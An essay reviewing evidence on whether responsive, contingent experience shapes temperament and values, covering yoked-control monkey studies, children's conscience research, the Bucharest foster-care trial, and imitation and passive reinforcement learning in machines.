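*Choice, control, and animal welfare* describes how Seligman and Maier repeatedly gave dogs inescapable electric shocks. The dogs later made no attempt to escape shocks they could have avoided, which the researchers called *learned helplessness*. We should not expect the same outcome in every animal that lacks control over something, because the yoked monkeys lacked control only over things they liked.

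The experiment is also effectively smaller than its twenty monkeys suggest, because they lived in five groups and cage-mates influence each other. One bold infant might encourage three others to explore, so the main comparison is closer to two groups against two than to eight independent animals against eight.

*Environmental Control, Social Context, and Individual Differences in Behavioral and Cortisol Responses* (Roma, Champoux and Suomi, 2006) reports on 12 infant rhesus monkeys raised with surrogate mothers and peers. For 12 weeks, some infants could get treats by pressing a lever in their home cage, while yoked infants got treats whether or not they pressed. At five months, the researchers put the infants in an unfamiliar place, both in groups and alone.

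Infants that had controlled their treats were more active there and had a smaller rise in cortisol, a stress hormone, but only when they were alone. Company may have reassured the yoked infants enough to hide the difference. In any case, the benefit depended on the situation, so it is not much like a stable trait.

Roma and colleagues also found that the infants that pressed the lever more were more active and less stressed in the unfamiliar place. This correlation could arise because practice at controlling things builds confidence, or because confident infants press levers more to begin with.

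There is some evidence that the effects of control last. *Rearing paradigm in a nonhuman primate affects response to beta-CCE challenge* (1988) compares monkeys that had control over food, water and treats during their first year with yoked monkeys, which did not. At 18 to 24 months, researchers gave both groups a drug that was supposed to cause anxiety. It mostly produced aggression instead, chiefly in the monkeys that had grown up with control. Cortisol rose in both groups, but more in the yoked monkeys.

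The two groups still differed at least six months after the first year ended, and the difference showed up under pressure. With only one group of each kind, though, a few quarrelsome animals could have caused some of the difference. Even if early control gave these monkeys a lasting disposition to be more aggressive, that is not obviously a better outcome.

### Moving surrogates and dogs

A lever gives a monkey control over events, but it is not much of a companion. Other researchers varied the monkeys' substitute mothers instead.

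Mason and Berkson (1975) compared infant monkeys raised with artificial mothers that moved and infants whose artificial mothers stayed still. Infants with stationary mothers tended to develop a habit of rocking their bodies, which is common in monkeys that grow up alone, while infants with moving mothers generally did not. However, Brunelli, Blake and Willits (2014), in *Effects of a mechanical response-contingent surrogate on the development of behaviors*, cite the same experiment as evidence that a moving mother may not make infants explore more and does not change how much they suck their fingers and toes.

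A surrogate can move without responding to what the infant does. If movement alone prevents rocking, then rocking is poor evidence that an animal lacked such responses, even though it is one of the most familiar signs of deprivation.

William Mason and his collaborators also raised monkeys with dogs. Wood, Mason and Kenney (1979), in *Contrasts in visual responsiveness and emotional arousal between rhesus monkeys*, compared these monkeys with others raised with inanimate surrogates. Both groups lived in outdoor cages with plenty to look at, so a lack of things to see could not explain any difference between them. When the monkeys were between 18 and 30 months old, the researchers showed them coloured slides. The monkeys raised with dogs looked at the slides more often and for longer, and reacted more to how new and complex the pictures were.

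The monkeys raised with dogs also called more and had higher heart rates and larger changes in cortisol. Those raised with inanimate surrogates spent more time on most kinds of behaviour directed at their own bodies. The larger cortisol changes count against the idea that a responsive upbringing simply makes animals calmer, whereas Roma and colleagues found smaller cortisol reactions in monkeys that had controlled their treats. The tests were very different, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Perhaps the monkeys raised with dogs were more interested in the slides rather than more afraid of them.

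Differences in intelligence were harder to find. In *Cognitive style*, Capitanio and Mason (2000) gave monkeys from the two kinds of upbringing four sets of problems over five years, and both groups did about equally well on most measures. But the monkeys raised with dogs used consistent strategies, which the researchers did not find in the others. The two groups had earlier differed in their ability to take part in complex social interactions. Capitanio and Mason suggest that growing up with a living companion encourages a style of problem solving that is useful in both social and nonsocial situations.

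Attachment is the outcome closest to a value, since an attached animal prefers one companion to others and seeks it out when distressed. *Formation and expression of filial attachment in rhesus monkeys* (Mason and Capitanio, 1988) measured how much infants stayed near their dog or surrogate and clung to it, and how much its presence calmed them in an unfamiliar room. Some infants were only weakly attached at two months, but all were attached by four months. They preferred their own companion to a stranger of the same type, and seeing it without touching it also had an effect. The attachment was still present at 44 months, when testing ended.

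Monkeys raised with inanimate surrogates formed lasting attachments, as did those raised with dogs. Mason and Capitanio conclude that the two groups differed mainly in how responsive the monkeys were, rather than in the process of attachment itself. Young monkeys can therefore become lastingly attached to something that never responds to them. Infant monkeys cling by nature and probably need very little encouragement to become attached, so the finding may not extend to preferences that an animal has to learn from scratch.

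The dogs' other benefits to the monkeys may not have come from responsiveness alone. A dog responds when a monkey pulls its tail, but it is also warm, moves around, makes noises, starts games and behaves differently from day to day. A yoked control, which could isolate the effect of responsiveness, is practical with treats or recorded calls but very hard to arrange with a dog.

### A mechanical mother that responded

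Brunelli and colleagues built a surrogate mother for infant rhesus monkeys, a cylinder with a cover of imitation sheep's wool, soft arms and a milk bottle on top. When an infant pressed a patch on the front, a vibrating heartbeat started, and when it squeezed a pacifier, it heard a friendly call recorded from rhesus mothers. Six infants had this surrogate. Another six had one that looked the same but made no heartbeat or call, and the researchers had tightened its chain so that it moved less.

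The monkeys lived alone with their surrogates for about their first month and then in pairs, with a surrogate for each. Observers recorded the monkeys' behaviour for about five months. The two kinds of surrogate produced no significant differences in any behaviour the observers measured.

Having any surrogate did seem to matter. Brunelli and colleagues combined the 12 infants and compared them with 10 from the previous year, raised in similar conditions but with a small stuffed animal instead. Infants with surrogates foraged in 11.4% of the short intervals observers scored, against 3.4% for the earlier infants. They explored things other than the surrogate with their hands and mouths in 29% of intervals, against 21.9%, and clung to their partners about half as often.

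Excessive clinging is a serious problem for monkeys raised with only a peer, because an infant held by another can't explore much. But the result for clinging only just reached statistical significance (p = .047), and the difference was not significant for clinging that an infant started or returned. The comparison group was also raised in a different year, which weakens the comparison.

The study found no difference between the two surrogates, but it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. An ordinary comparison of six animals with six has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 1.8 standard deviations, roughly the average difference in height between men and women. The infants also lived in pairs, so the study was really comparing three pairs with three.

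The surrogate's responses were also weak. It could produce only a heartbeat and one call, and sometimes not even those, because wires came loose and batteries failed. The monkeys in the lever experiments controlled food and treats, which presumably mattered much more to them.

The observers also watched the infants only in their home cages, usually with a partner. Roma and colleagues found a benefit from control only when an infant was alone in an unfamiliar place, and Mineka and colleagues found one when they used a toy robot and an unfamiliar playroom. Brunelli and colleagues may therefore have observed the infants where a difference was least likely to appear. Every infant in their experiment also had a partner, and a partner that plays, pulls and clings back provides far more responses than a button does.

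Finally, the unresponsive surrogate never produced a heartbeat or a call, so it was not a yoked control. These infants received less stimulation as well as less control.

### What control explains

The lever experiments are the best evidence that control over events affects temperament, because they had yoked controls. The reduced fear, greater exploration and smaller stress reaction when alone can be attributed to control, although the samples are small and the effects depended on the situation. Movement probably explains why some infants with artificial mothers did not rock. The infants with mechanical surrogates foraged more and clung less, most likely because they had something soft to hold and feed from. The dogs affected attention and problem solving as living companions, but it is not known which of their qualities produced these effects.

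Each experiment removed only one source of responses, which may be why the damage was often modest. The yoked monkeys still had cage-mates, and the kittens could still change what they saw by turning their heads.

Taking away a mother does more harm. *Primate Evidence on the Late Health Effects of Early Life Adversity* (Conti, Hansman and colleagues, 2012) analysed the health records of 231 rhesus monkeys randomly assigned at birth to grow up with their mothers, with peers, or with a surrogate and peers. Growing up without a mother caused long-term damage to the monkeys' health, and a normal social life later did not make up for it. This sample is far larger than any in the experiments on control, but the motherless monkeys lost milk, warmth, movement and protection as well as a mother's responses. Children who grow up in institutions often lose several of these at once too.

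## Does responsive care shape children's values?

A child who has learned a rule may follow it only while an adult is watching. To find out whether responsive care affects values as well as skills, researchers need to see what children do when they think they are alone.

The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska and collaborators at the University of Iowa have run tests of this kind since the 1990s. *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation* (Kochanska and Aksan, 2006) reviews three of the group's studies, each of which followed about 100 families starting when the children were infants or toddlers. The paper treats conscience as an inner guide made up of moral feelings such as guilt, moral conduct, and an understanding of rules.

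### Testing a young child's conscience

In the guilt test, an experimenter hands the child an object that she says is very special to her, and the child promises to be careful. The object, which the researchers have rigged, then falls apart. The experimenter expresses mild regret, waits a minute, asks the child what happened and leaves the room for 30 seconds. She comes back with an intact copy, as if she had mended the original, and reassures the child. Coders score how much the child looked away, tensed up, confessed or apologised.

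The conduct tests leave the child alone with a temptation. In some, a parent forbids the child to touch some very attractive toys, or asks the child to tidy up, and then leaves. In another, the child plays a game for prizes under rules that make it almost impossible to win without cheating. Coders time how long the child resists the temptation.

These tests fit the idea that what an agent gives up reveals its values. But a child may leave the toys alone because she accepts the rule, because she is afraid of being found out, or because she is good at resisting impulses. Kochanska and Aksan found that *effortful control*, the skill of holding back what one most wants to do and doing something else, predicted good conduct more strongly than fearfulness did. The conduct tests therefore partly measure this skill. The guilt test largely avoids this problem, because the child has nothing left to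 resist once the object has broken. However, fearful toddlers showed more guilt, and the signs of guilt, such as looking away and tensing up, may also be signs of fear.

Researchers also use questionnaires. *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules* describes one in which mothers say whether their child "rarely repeats previously prohibited behavior even if adult is not present". Mothers can only guess at this, so the behavioural tests are better evidence, though Kochanska and Aksan report that mothers' answers broadly agree with them.

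Children's consciences were fairly consistent in the third and fourth years of life. Those who followed one rule when alone tended to follow others, and those who were more distressed after a mishap were somewhat more likely to behave well. But these tendencies explained less than half of the variation in any single test. Scores at one age typically correlated with scores at a later age at about 0.3 to 0.6, which means the earlier score predicted roughly 9% to 36% of the variation in the later one. Young children seem to have a moral disposition, but a lot can still change it.

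### Responsive relationships and willing children

One child may tidy up gladly and another only because her mother keeps telling her to. Kochanska, building on an idea from the psychologist Eleanor Maccoby, calls the first kind of obedience *committed compliance* and the second *situational compliance*, and regards the willing attitude as the earliest form of conscience. Children who showed more committed compliance behaved better when nobody was watching. They also gave more moral answers to made-up dilemmas that set their own interests against someone else's welfare.

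Kochanska attributes this willingness to a *mutually responsive orientation*, a relationship in which parent and child respond to each other, cooperate and enjoy each other's company. Because the child likes being with the parent, she follows the parent's requests more readily. Eventually she treats the parent's rules as her own and follows them when she is alone.

Responsive care is much broader than contingent feedback. It includes adapting to the child's needs, the child's responses to the parent, and good moods on both sides. A yoked control could separate the effects of some of these, but nobody could ethically raise a child for years on responses meant for another child.

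The evidence comes from studies that followed families over time. Kochanska, in *Mutually Responsive Orientation between Mothers and Their Young Children*, found that mothers in more responsive pairs relied less on power over the child, and their children had taken on more of their mothers' values and rules. Kochanska and Murray (2000), in *Mother-Child Mutually Responsive Orientation and Conscience Development*, tested 83 children in their early school years, both alone and with other children. Children who had more responsive relationships with their mothers as toddlers and preschoolers later had stronger consciences, even after the researchers accounted for earlier conscience. The relationship in toddlerhood also had a direct link to later conscience that the relationship at preschool age did not explain.

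Kochanska, Forman and colleagues (2005), in *Pathways to conscience*, measured each supposed cause before its effect. They observed mothers with their children at 9, 14 and 22 months, then measured possible mediating factors at 33 months, guilt at 45 months, and conduct and moral understanding at 56 months. A responsive relationship predicted guilt directly. It predicted conduct through the child's enjoyment of time with the mother and through committed compliance, and moral understanding through enjoyment.

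*Power assertion* (getting obedience through threats, force or stern commands) explained nothing further once the researchers had included the other two factors. But in *Mother-Child and Father-Child Mutually Responsive Orientation in the First 2 Years*, Kochanska, Aksan and colleagues found that mothers' lower use of power assertion fully accounted for the link between a responsive relationship and children's acceptance of rules. With fathers, a responsive relationship predicted the child's self-regulation, but none of the proposed explanations held up. The association has therefore replicated better than the explanation for it.

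Responsiveness also predicts concern for others, which is closer to a value than tidying up is. *The evolved nest, oxytocin functioning, and prosocial development* describes a study of mothers' responsiveness when their babies were ten months old. In empathy tests at 18 months, the children of more responsive mothers showed more concerned attention and were less distressed themselves. The lower distress matters because a toddler who is overwhelmed by someone else's crying may just want to get away.

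Kochanska and Aksan call the links between responsive relationships and conduct robust because they recur across ages, samples and measures, but links can recur consistently and still be small.

### Giving reasons

A rival explanation is that children's values depend more on what parents say. The psychologist Martin Hoffman argued that children learn moral rules best through *induction*, in which a parent points out how the child's behaviour affects someone else. A father might tell his daughter, "He's crying because you knocked down his tower." She feels some of the boy's distress, realises that she caused it, and feels guilty. Her father has to be firm enough to get her attention, but if he shouts or threatens, she will probably think about her own punishment instead. Hoffman thought that children later remember the reason and forget who gave it, so the rule comes to feel like their own.

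Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow (1994) divided the process into two steps. The child has to perceive the parent's message accurately and then accept it. Suppose a mother on the telephone tells her son off for hitting his sister. He may misunderstand and conclude that he should be quiet during telephone calls. Even if he understands her, he may reject the message because he thinks she was unfair, or because he doesn't much care what she wants.

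Adaptive feedback should help with accurate perception, because a parent who notices a misunderstanding can correct it. Acceptance probably depends more on the relationship. The reason doesn't have to respond to anything the child has done, since a child can learn from a picture book that hitting hurts. If Hoffman is right, children could get part of what they need from a script, but nobody would notice when a child misunderstood it.

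The two explanations may apply to different children. Kochanska and Aksan report that gentle discipline predicted good behaviour without supervision mainly in fearful children, who become uneasy after even a mild rebuke. Fearless children barely react to a mild rebuke, and harsher treatment tends to make them angry. For them, a secure attachment and a responsive mother were better predictors. The researchers found a similar pattern when they measured fearfulness by changes in skin conductance instead of by behaviour.

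*Annual Research Review*, which examines early conduct problems, reports that a responsive relationship with the mother predicted fewer later conduct problems in some young children but not in others. The prediction held for children high in *callous-unemotional traits*, such as a lack of guilt and of concern for others. A responsive relationship may therefore matter most for children who do not feel bad easily, while others can acquire a conscience in more than one way.

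Children don't accept every rule from an adult they trust. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, notes that three- and four-year-olds question rules from people in authority when they think the rules are unfair or harmful. Railton also emphasises how much infants learn about people by watching them interact with one another, which requires no response to the infant. The conscience tests use harmless rules, so they cannot distinguish a child who cares about doing right from one who would willingly obey any rule her mother made. A responsive parent can presumably pass on bad values too.

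### Shared genes and agreeable children

Parents give their children genes as well as care. Kochanska found that mothers who were better at taking other people's perspectives were more likely to form responsive relationships with their children. If that ability is partly heritable, their children may be considerate because they inherited it, regardless of how responsive their mothers were.

The influence could also run from child to parent. It is easy to be responsive to a cheerful toddler who does what she is asked, and she may go on to follow rules because she was agreeable all along. This problem is especially serious for mutually responsive orientation, because the measure includes the child's cooperation and good mood, so researchers are partly using a child's cooperativeness at one age to predict it at another.

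Kochanska's group adjusted for earlier conscience in several analyses, and for child defiance when they studied power assertion. These adjustments remove only part of the problem, because a few observations of a two-year-old are a rough measure of her character. Genes can also affect behaviour that appears only later.

The results for fearless children count somewhat against a purely genetic explanation. If mothers simply passed on agreeableness, their responsiveness should predict good conduct about equally well in fearful and fearless children. A more complex genetic explanation could still account for the difference, and only experiments can determine which explanation is right.

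### An adult who copies the baby

An experimenter can vary how she responds to a baby regardless of the baby's genes or temperament. In *Imitation recognition and its prosocial effects in 6-month old infants*, sixteen infants sat on their mothers' laps while an experimenter responded to each of them in four ways, for two minutes each and in varying order. She copied everything the infant did as a mirror would, copied it with the opposite side of her body, or copied only the infant's body movements while keeping her face still and staying silent. In the fourth condition, she responded whenever the infant acted, but with one of three set actions, such as waving and saying hello.

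When she mirrored the infants, they looked at her for an average of 92 seconds, compared with 60 seconds when she responded without copying them. They smiled for 34 seconds rather than 18, and leaned or reached towards her for 21 seconds rather than 5. They were much less attentive and smiled much less when she copied them with a still face than when she mirrored them fully.

The infant's behaviour determines when the adult acts in both the copying and non-copying conditions, but it also determines what the adult does in the copying conditions. Since the feedback is contingent in both cases, the experiment suggests that it matters how closely a response matches the infant's behaviour, as well as when it comes. The non-copying condition was also a fair stand-in for normal play, because infants in it looked and smiled for about as long as a separate group playing with their own mothers.

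But an adult who copies a baby makes movements as varied as the baby's, while the other responses came from a list of three. Some of the extra interest may have been interest in variety. A yoked control, in which the adult copied a different baby's movements, would help separate interest in variety from interest in being copied.

The effect was also brief. After each two-minute period, the experimenter sat still and expressionless for 30 seconds, and the infants' looking, smiling and reaching during these pauses did not reliably depend on how she had just treated them. Smiling at an adult who copies you is sociable, but it doesn't show concern for other people. A better test would be whether being imitated makes a child kinder to someone other than the imitator.

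### Training parents to respond

Randomised trials of parent training last longer and change something closer to everyday care. *Parenting interventions to support parent/child attachment and psychosocial adjustment* reviews programmes for foster and adoptive parents, who usually do not share genes with the child as birth parents do. The review combined ten studies of programmes based on attachment theory, which typically teach parents to notice a child's signals and respond sensitively. Children's overall adjustment was 0.37 standard deviations better at the end of the programmes (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.65).

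That would be a worthwhile improvement, but the caregivers themselves rated the children. A mother who has just spent weeks learning to understand her son may well describe him more kindly even if he has not changed.

A larger trial found no benefit. *Infant mental health services for birth and foster families* recruited 488 children under six who were entering foster care in Scotland or England. Some families went to a specialist infant mental health team, and others received the usual social work assessment. Two and a half years later, the average mental health scores of the two groups differed by 0.32 points (95% confidence interval −1.21 to 1.85). Among the birth families who had complied with the service, the estimated effect was 0.43 points, which is also indistinguishable from zero. The specialist team also advised courts on where children should live, so the trial was only partly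 a test of more responsive parenting.

Teaching the desired feelings directly has not clearly worked either. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* describes a six-week compassion course for teenagers in foster care, who afterwards rated themselves no less callous than teenagers on the waiting list did. Six weeks at the age of 14 or 15 is short compared with an upbringing, so the result is weak evidence about what a longer course might do.

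The two larger bodies of evidence concern adjustment and mental health. Neither is a direct measure of values, because a child can be selfish while happy and well behaved, or very kind despite being anxious. A trial aimed at values would train parents in responsive care, then observe whether their children, when left alone, play with toys they were told not to touch.

### The Bucharest experiment

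The strongest causal evidence about early care comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* brings together nearly 20 years of its results. The researchers studied 136 children, aged about 6 to 31 months, in six Romanian institutions where each caregiver looked after many children. They randomly assigned 68 children to foster families and 68 to care as usual, which at first meant staying in the institution.

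Foster care barely existed in Bucharest, so the project recruited 56 families itself. Social workers helped the foster parents understand the children's behaviour in light of their time in the institution, and encouraged them to commit to the child. Random assignment addresses both main objections to Kochanska's studies, because inherited traits could not determine which group a child joined and appealing children were no more likely to get a foster family.

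The benefits of foster care varied widely between outcomes. The table shows the foster care group's average advantage from 30 months to 16–18 years, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Benefit of foster care | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| IQ | 0.39 | Intelligence |
| Height, weight and head size | 0.28 | Physical growth |
| Resting brain activity | 0.06 (not significant) | Brain development |
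| Failure to seek comfort from anyone | 0.61 | Attachment |
| Indiscriminate friendliness to strangers | 0.35 | Attachment |
| Anxiety and low mood | 0.22 | Emotional health |
| Inattention and hyperactivity | 0.05 (not significant) | Attention |
| Aggression and rule-breaking | 0.15 (not significant) | Conduct |

Foster care helped most with attachment and intelligence. Its average effect on conduct, the outcome in the table closest to values, was small and uncertain. Aggression and rule-breaking barely differed between the groups when the children were young, but by adolescence the foster care group was doing moderately better. But teenagers may behave well for reasons that have little to do with values.

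Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015) came closer to answering this question in *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*. They measured callous-unemotional traits in 95 of the children at about age twelve and three-quarters. Children who had lived in institutions had higher levels of these traits on average than 50 children who had never lived in one. Among boys, those assigned to foster care had significantly lower levels than those assigned to usual care.

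The result is less secure than it first appears. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care* reports that, for girls and boys together, average callousness scores did not differ significantly between foster care and usual care. But children in usual care were 7.2 times as likely to score above a cut-off for high callousness. Both can be true if foster care mainly prevented extreme cases. However, a sample of 95 probably contains few extreme cases, so the true ratio could be much smaller. Parents and caregivers provided the scores, and the Bucharest researchers acknowledge that foster parents may describe children more favourably than other caregivers do.

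Humphreys and colleagues then asked which part of the foster parents' care had helped the boys. Caregivers' responsiveness to distress when the boys were 42 months old statistically accounted for some of the benefit, while their warmth did not. This comparison is valuable because most research cannot separate the two. *Developing kind emotions in caring environments*, a 2026 review, for example, describes research on "positive parenting", a term that covers support, warmth, responsiveness and sensitivity.

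The researchers assigned boys to families at random but could not control how responsive each family was. A boy who seeks comfort when he is hurt is easier to respond to than one who pushes people away, and he may already be less callous. Responsiveness reached statistical significance and warmth did not, but this doesn't prove that responsiveness mattered more, especially in a sample of perhaps fifty boys.

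Foster care changed nearly everything else about the children's lives. They gained a home, a stable adult, more conversation, more things to do and protection from the other hazards of an institution. Their IQs also rose, which may have made it easier for them to understand rules and foresee trouble. Like the monkeys that grew up without mothers, the children who stayed behind lacked far more than responsive care. The trial shows that moving young children from institutions to good families helps them, but it is much weaker evidence about which part of family life helps.

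### Changing the orphanage

The St Petersburg–USA Orphanage Research Team (2008) changed how staff cared for children who remained in institutions. One orphanage trained its caregivers to be warmer and more responsive and also reorganised their work, a second provided only the training, and a third carried on as before. *Interventions to promote child development in institutionalized children* lists ways that such programmes reorganise care, including smaller groups, fewer different caregivers for each child, one main caregiver, and uninterrupted "family time".

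This comes closer to testing responsive care than foster care does, because the children stay in the same building and keep much of the same daily life. But the reorganisation also means that the people around them change less often, and with only three orphanages, differences between the institutions could affect the results. *Improving care quality and preventing maltreatment in institutional care* reports that training and reorganisation together had benefits for up to six years.

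Others have adapted the approach. *Case report* describes how the St Petersburg project's specialists trained professionals in Kazakhstan, who then trained the staff of two institutions there. According to *Interventions to promote child development*, programmes of this general kind have improved children's social, emotional, motor, cognitive, language and physical development. These outcomes don't include how children behave when unsupervised.

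The clearest change in values in this research was in the adults. *Sustainability of effects and secondary long-term outcomes* followed orphanage caregivers for a year after a two-week course on avoiding violence. At the end of the year, the caregivers still reported approving less of violent discipline and maltreating the children less. They would know which answers the course's organisers hoped for, so observations of their behaviour would be more convincing. If the change was real, a fairly short course can shift adults' attitudes for at least a year.

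### Do the effects last?

Most of the benefits in the Bucharest trial appeared by 30 months and were still present at 16 to 18 years. Effects of early interventions don't usually last that long. The trial probably understates the benefit of staying with a family. By 18, all but 13 of the children in the usual-care group had also moved to families, and 37 of the 65 children followed in the foster care group had left their original foster parents. The researchers analyzed all the children in their randomly assigned groups regardless of later moves, so the trial mostly compares an early move to a carefully supported family with a later move to an ordinary one.

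The timing of the move into foster care mattered less as the children grew up. Within the foster care group, those who had moved earlier did better on IQ and resting brain activity, but not on physical growth. When the researchers combined these three outcomes, the advantage of an earlier move was clear in early childhood but had largely faded by 16. Staying with the same foster family made no clear difference in early childhood, but by adolescence the children who had stayed had fewer psychological problems than those who had left their foster family, by 0.25 standard deviations. Some of that difference may arise because families are more likely to give up on a difficult teenager, although the two groups had been similar at the start. Continuing care may also maintain what early care began, in which case good early years would not be enough on their own.

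Hedrih (2026), in *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later*, reports on 93 of the participants at an average age of nearly 19. In communication, social skills and looking after themselves, participants originally assigned to foster care functioned at the level of a typical 15-year-old, and those assigned to usual care at the level of a typical 12-year-old. Both groups were well behind young people who had never lived in an institution. The quality of care they received at 12 and 16 helped explain the difference between the two groups, which again suggests that later care matters.

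Again, these are skills. The studies that Kochanska and Aksan review cover the first six years of life, and Humphreys and colleagues measured callousness at age twelve. None of this research tested whether adults who had responsive care as children keep their values when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

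## Can a machine learn to act from another agent's experience?

With machines, researchers can run a long yoked control that would be unethical with children. They can give two game-playing programs exactly the same experience, let only one choose what to do, and see how well each plays afterwards.

The simplest way to learn from someone else's experience is to copy their behaviour. A developer records an expert, which may be a person or another program, and trains the learner to choose whatever the expert chose in each situation. Researchers call this *behaviour cloning*, and supervised fine-tuning of a language model works the same way. The expert's choices do not depend on anything the learner does.

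### How small mistakes add up

A good driver's recordings show the view from the middle of the road. A program that learns from them will sooner or later drift towards the edge, where the view is unlike anything in the recordings. It is then more likely to make a second mistake, which takes it even further from what it has learned.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of slipping at each of 100 steps. If it never learned to recover, its first slip leaves it off course for the rest of the run. The chance that it is off course at step *t* is 1 − 0.99^*t*, which is 1% at the first step, 39% at the 50th and 63% at the last. These chances add up to an average of about 37 steps off course. If the agent recovers at once, each slip puts it off course for one step, so the average is one step.

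The problem grows faster than the length of the task. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of slipping at each step and can't recover, it spends on average about 5 steps off course in a run of 100, but about 19, nearly four times as many, in a run of 200.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives general bounds on how much worse a copy can do than the expert it imitates. If the copy errs at a rate ε in the situations the expert meets, its total penalty over *T* steps can exceed the expert's by up to *T*²ε. If ε is instead its error rate in the situations the copy itself meets, the excess is at most *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total when the expert takes over afterwards. In the example, *T*²ε is 100, the largest possible penalty for a run of 100 steps, so the first bound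 rules nothing out. But *uT*ε is only 1 if a wrong action adds at most 1 to the total. When recovery is impossible, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the second bound is no better than the first.

### Correcting the learner's own mistakes

A learner benefits from the second bound only if it trains on the situations it gets itself into. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to train learners this way. The learner first learns to copy the expert from recordings. It then acts for itself, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the right action. The developer adds these labels to the earlier examples, retrains the learner on all of them, and repeats. The feedback is contingent because the learner's behaviour determines which situations the expert labels. It doesn't have to be adaptive, since the expert can label the right action without knowing why the learner went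 wrong.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space. A program that copied a human player kept falling off, and more laps of expert driving did not help because the laps were all very similar and showed little about how to get back to the middle of the track. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the copying program often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a good distance away, so its recordings never showed how to get past an obstacle at close range.

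The benefit was smaller in a handwriting test, where a program read words one letter at a time and used its guess at the previous letter as a clue. It read 83.6% of characters correctly after ordinary training and 85.5% after DAgger. A wrong guess changed only that clue and left the image of the next letter the same. The harm from learning from a script therefore depends on how much the learner's actions change its next input.

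*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid losses in performance that grow with the square of the task's length, even if the learner can question the expert. Advice after a mistake is of little use if the learner can't recover from it.

Copying can also work better than the older bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied copying with the logarithmic loss, which developers also use to train language models. It penalises the learner more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner uses a single network, capable of matching the expert, at every step. The chance that the copy departs from the expert anywhere in a run then depends on the number of demonstrations, not their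 length. The example above assumed a 1% slip rate for runs of any length, but longer demonstrations contain more information, so the rate should fall as the runs get longer. Under these assumptions, no interactive method does better in general.

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, object that this analysis counts whole demonstrations, although experts put their effort into individual decisions. If researchers count labelled situations instead, asking the expert about situations the learner itself reaches provably beats copying, as long as mistakes are easy to fix and interactive labels don't take much more effort than recorded ones. On several of four simulated movement tasks, their interactive method, with half as many labels, did at least as well as copying.

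Copying is riskier when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that a simple imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that naturally damps disturbances. Planning several actions at a time or using more varied expert data can help. This result does not carry over to language models, because text consists of separate tokens.

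Robotics researchers still use DAgger. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), a robot learned from human demonstrations to fold a box and hang up a jacket, and got through 6.8% of the tasks on average. After one round of corrections to its own attempts, it got through 50.7%, and after a second round 79.8%. Each round also added data from the robot's own body, so some of the gain may not come from correcting mistakes. Labelling every situation takes a lot of an expert's time, and *Physical AI* (2026) describes a version in which the robot asks for help only when a situation is unfamiliar or the task seems likely to fail.

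### Two agents with the same experience

An agent can learn from rewards without an expert to copy. If it records its actions and rewards, a second agent might learn as much from the record as the first did from playing. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney tested this in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a design modelled on Held and Hein's experiment with kittens.

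Both agents used a neural network to estimate how much reward would follow each possible action. An agent of this kind usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. The active agent played a game and stored its most recent million steps, and both agents trained on identical samples from this store in the same order. The two networks had the same design but started with different random weights. The passive agent played only when the researchers tested it, and it learned nothing from the tests.

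This is a stricter yoked control than any of the animal experiments. The passive agent trained on every sample the active agent did, and each action was recorded with the result it led to, so neither inattention nor confusing events can explain a difference between the agents.

Even so, the passive agent generally failed to learn well across a set of 57 Atari games. Halfway through training, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average. Their estimates were similar for the actions the active agent usually took, but less similar for other actions. The disagreement is weaker evidence than the scores, because many choices in a game like *Pong* make no difference, and two agents that had each learned from their own play might also disagree often.

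The two networks differed only in their random starting weights. With the same starting weights, identical training would have kept them identical, and the passive agent would have played as well as the active one. Learning from a record is therefore not harmful in itself. The passive agent played worse because each network has its own errors, and the active agent's play reveals only the active agent's errors.

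In a second experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent and then made a copy with the same weights. They stopped training the original but let it keep playing, and trained the copy on those games. At first, the copy would have produced the same kind of experience itself, yet its scores fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. Training the copy on the original's last million steps instead slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

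The copy would have kept its skill without further training. This resembles the third test of a stable value, whether it survives later training, but the copy lost a skill. Points counted as success throughout, and the copy got worse at scoring them. The experiment did not test whether an agent might start pursuing something other than points.

### Why the passive agent fails

Suppose jumping over a barrel is worth 10 points and ducking is worth 2, and the active agent nearly always jumps. The passive agent's network wrongly estimates ducking at 11 points. When the researchers test the passive agent, it ducks and does badly. An active agent with the same error would also duck, but it would learn from the poor result and lower its estimate. The passive agent's data contain very little ducking, so its error persists.

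Ostrovski and colleagues tested three possible causes. One was *bootstrapping*, in which an agent uses its own estimates of later rewards as targets when it updates its earlier ones. This can spread errors, because an agent that overrates ducking also comes to overrate whatever leads to the barrel. When the researchers gave the passive agent targets from the active agent's network, it no longer overestimated its rewards compared with the active agent, but the gap in their scores shrank only slightly. The copy's play also collapsed when it trained directly on the total rewards from recorded games, without bootstrapping. Bootstrapping therefore makes the problem worse but does not cause it.

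The range of actions in the data mattered more. The passive agent did better relative to the active one when the active agent took random actions more often. It did not benefit when the game sometimes replaced an action with the previous one, which adds randomness without adding new choices. A larger store of past play helped somewhat, but mostly delayed the passive agent's decline.

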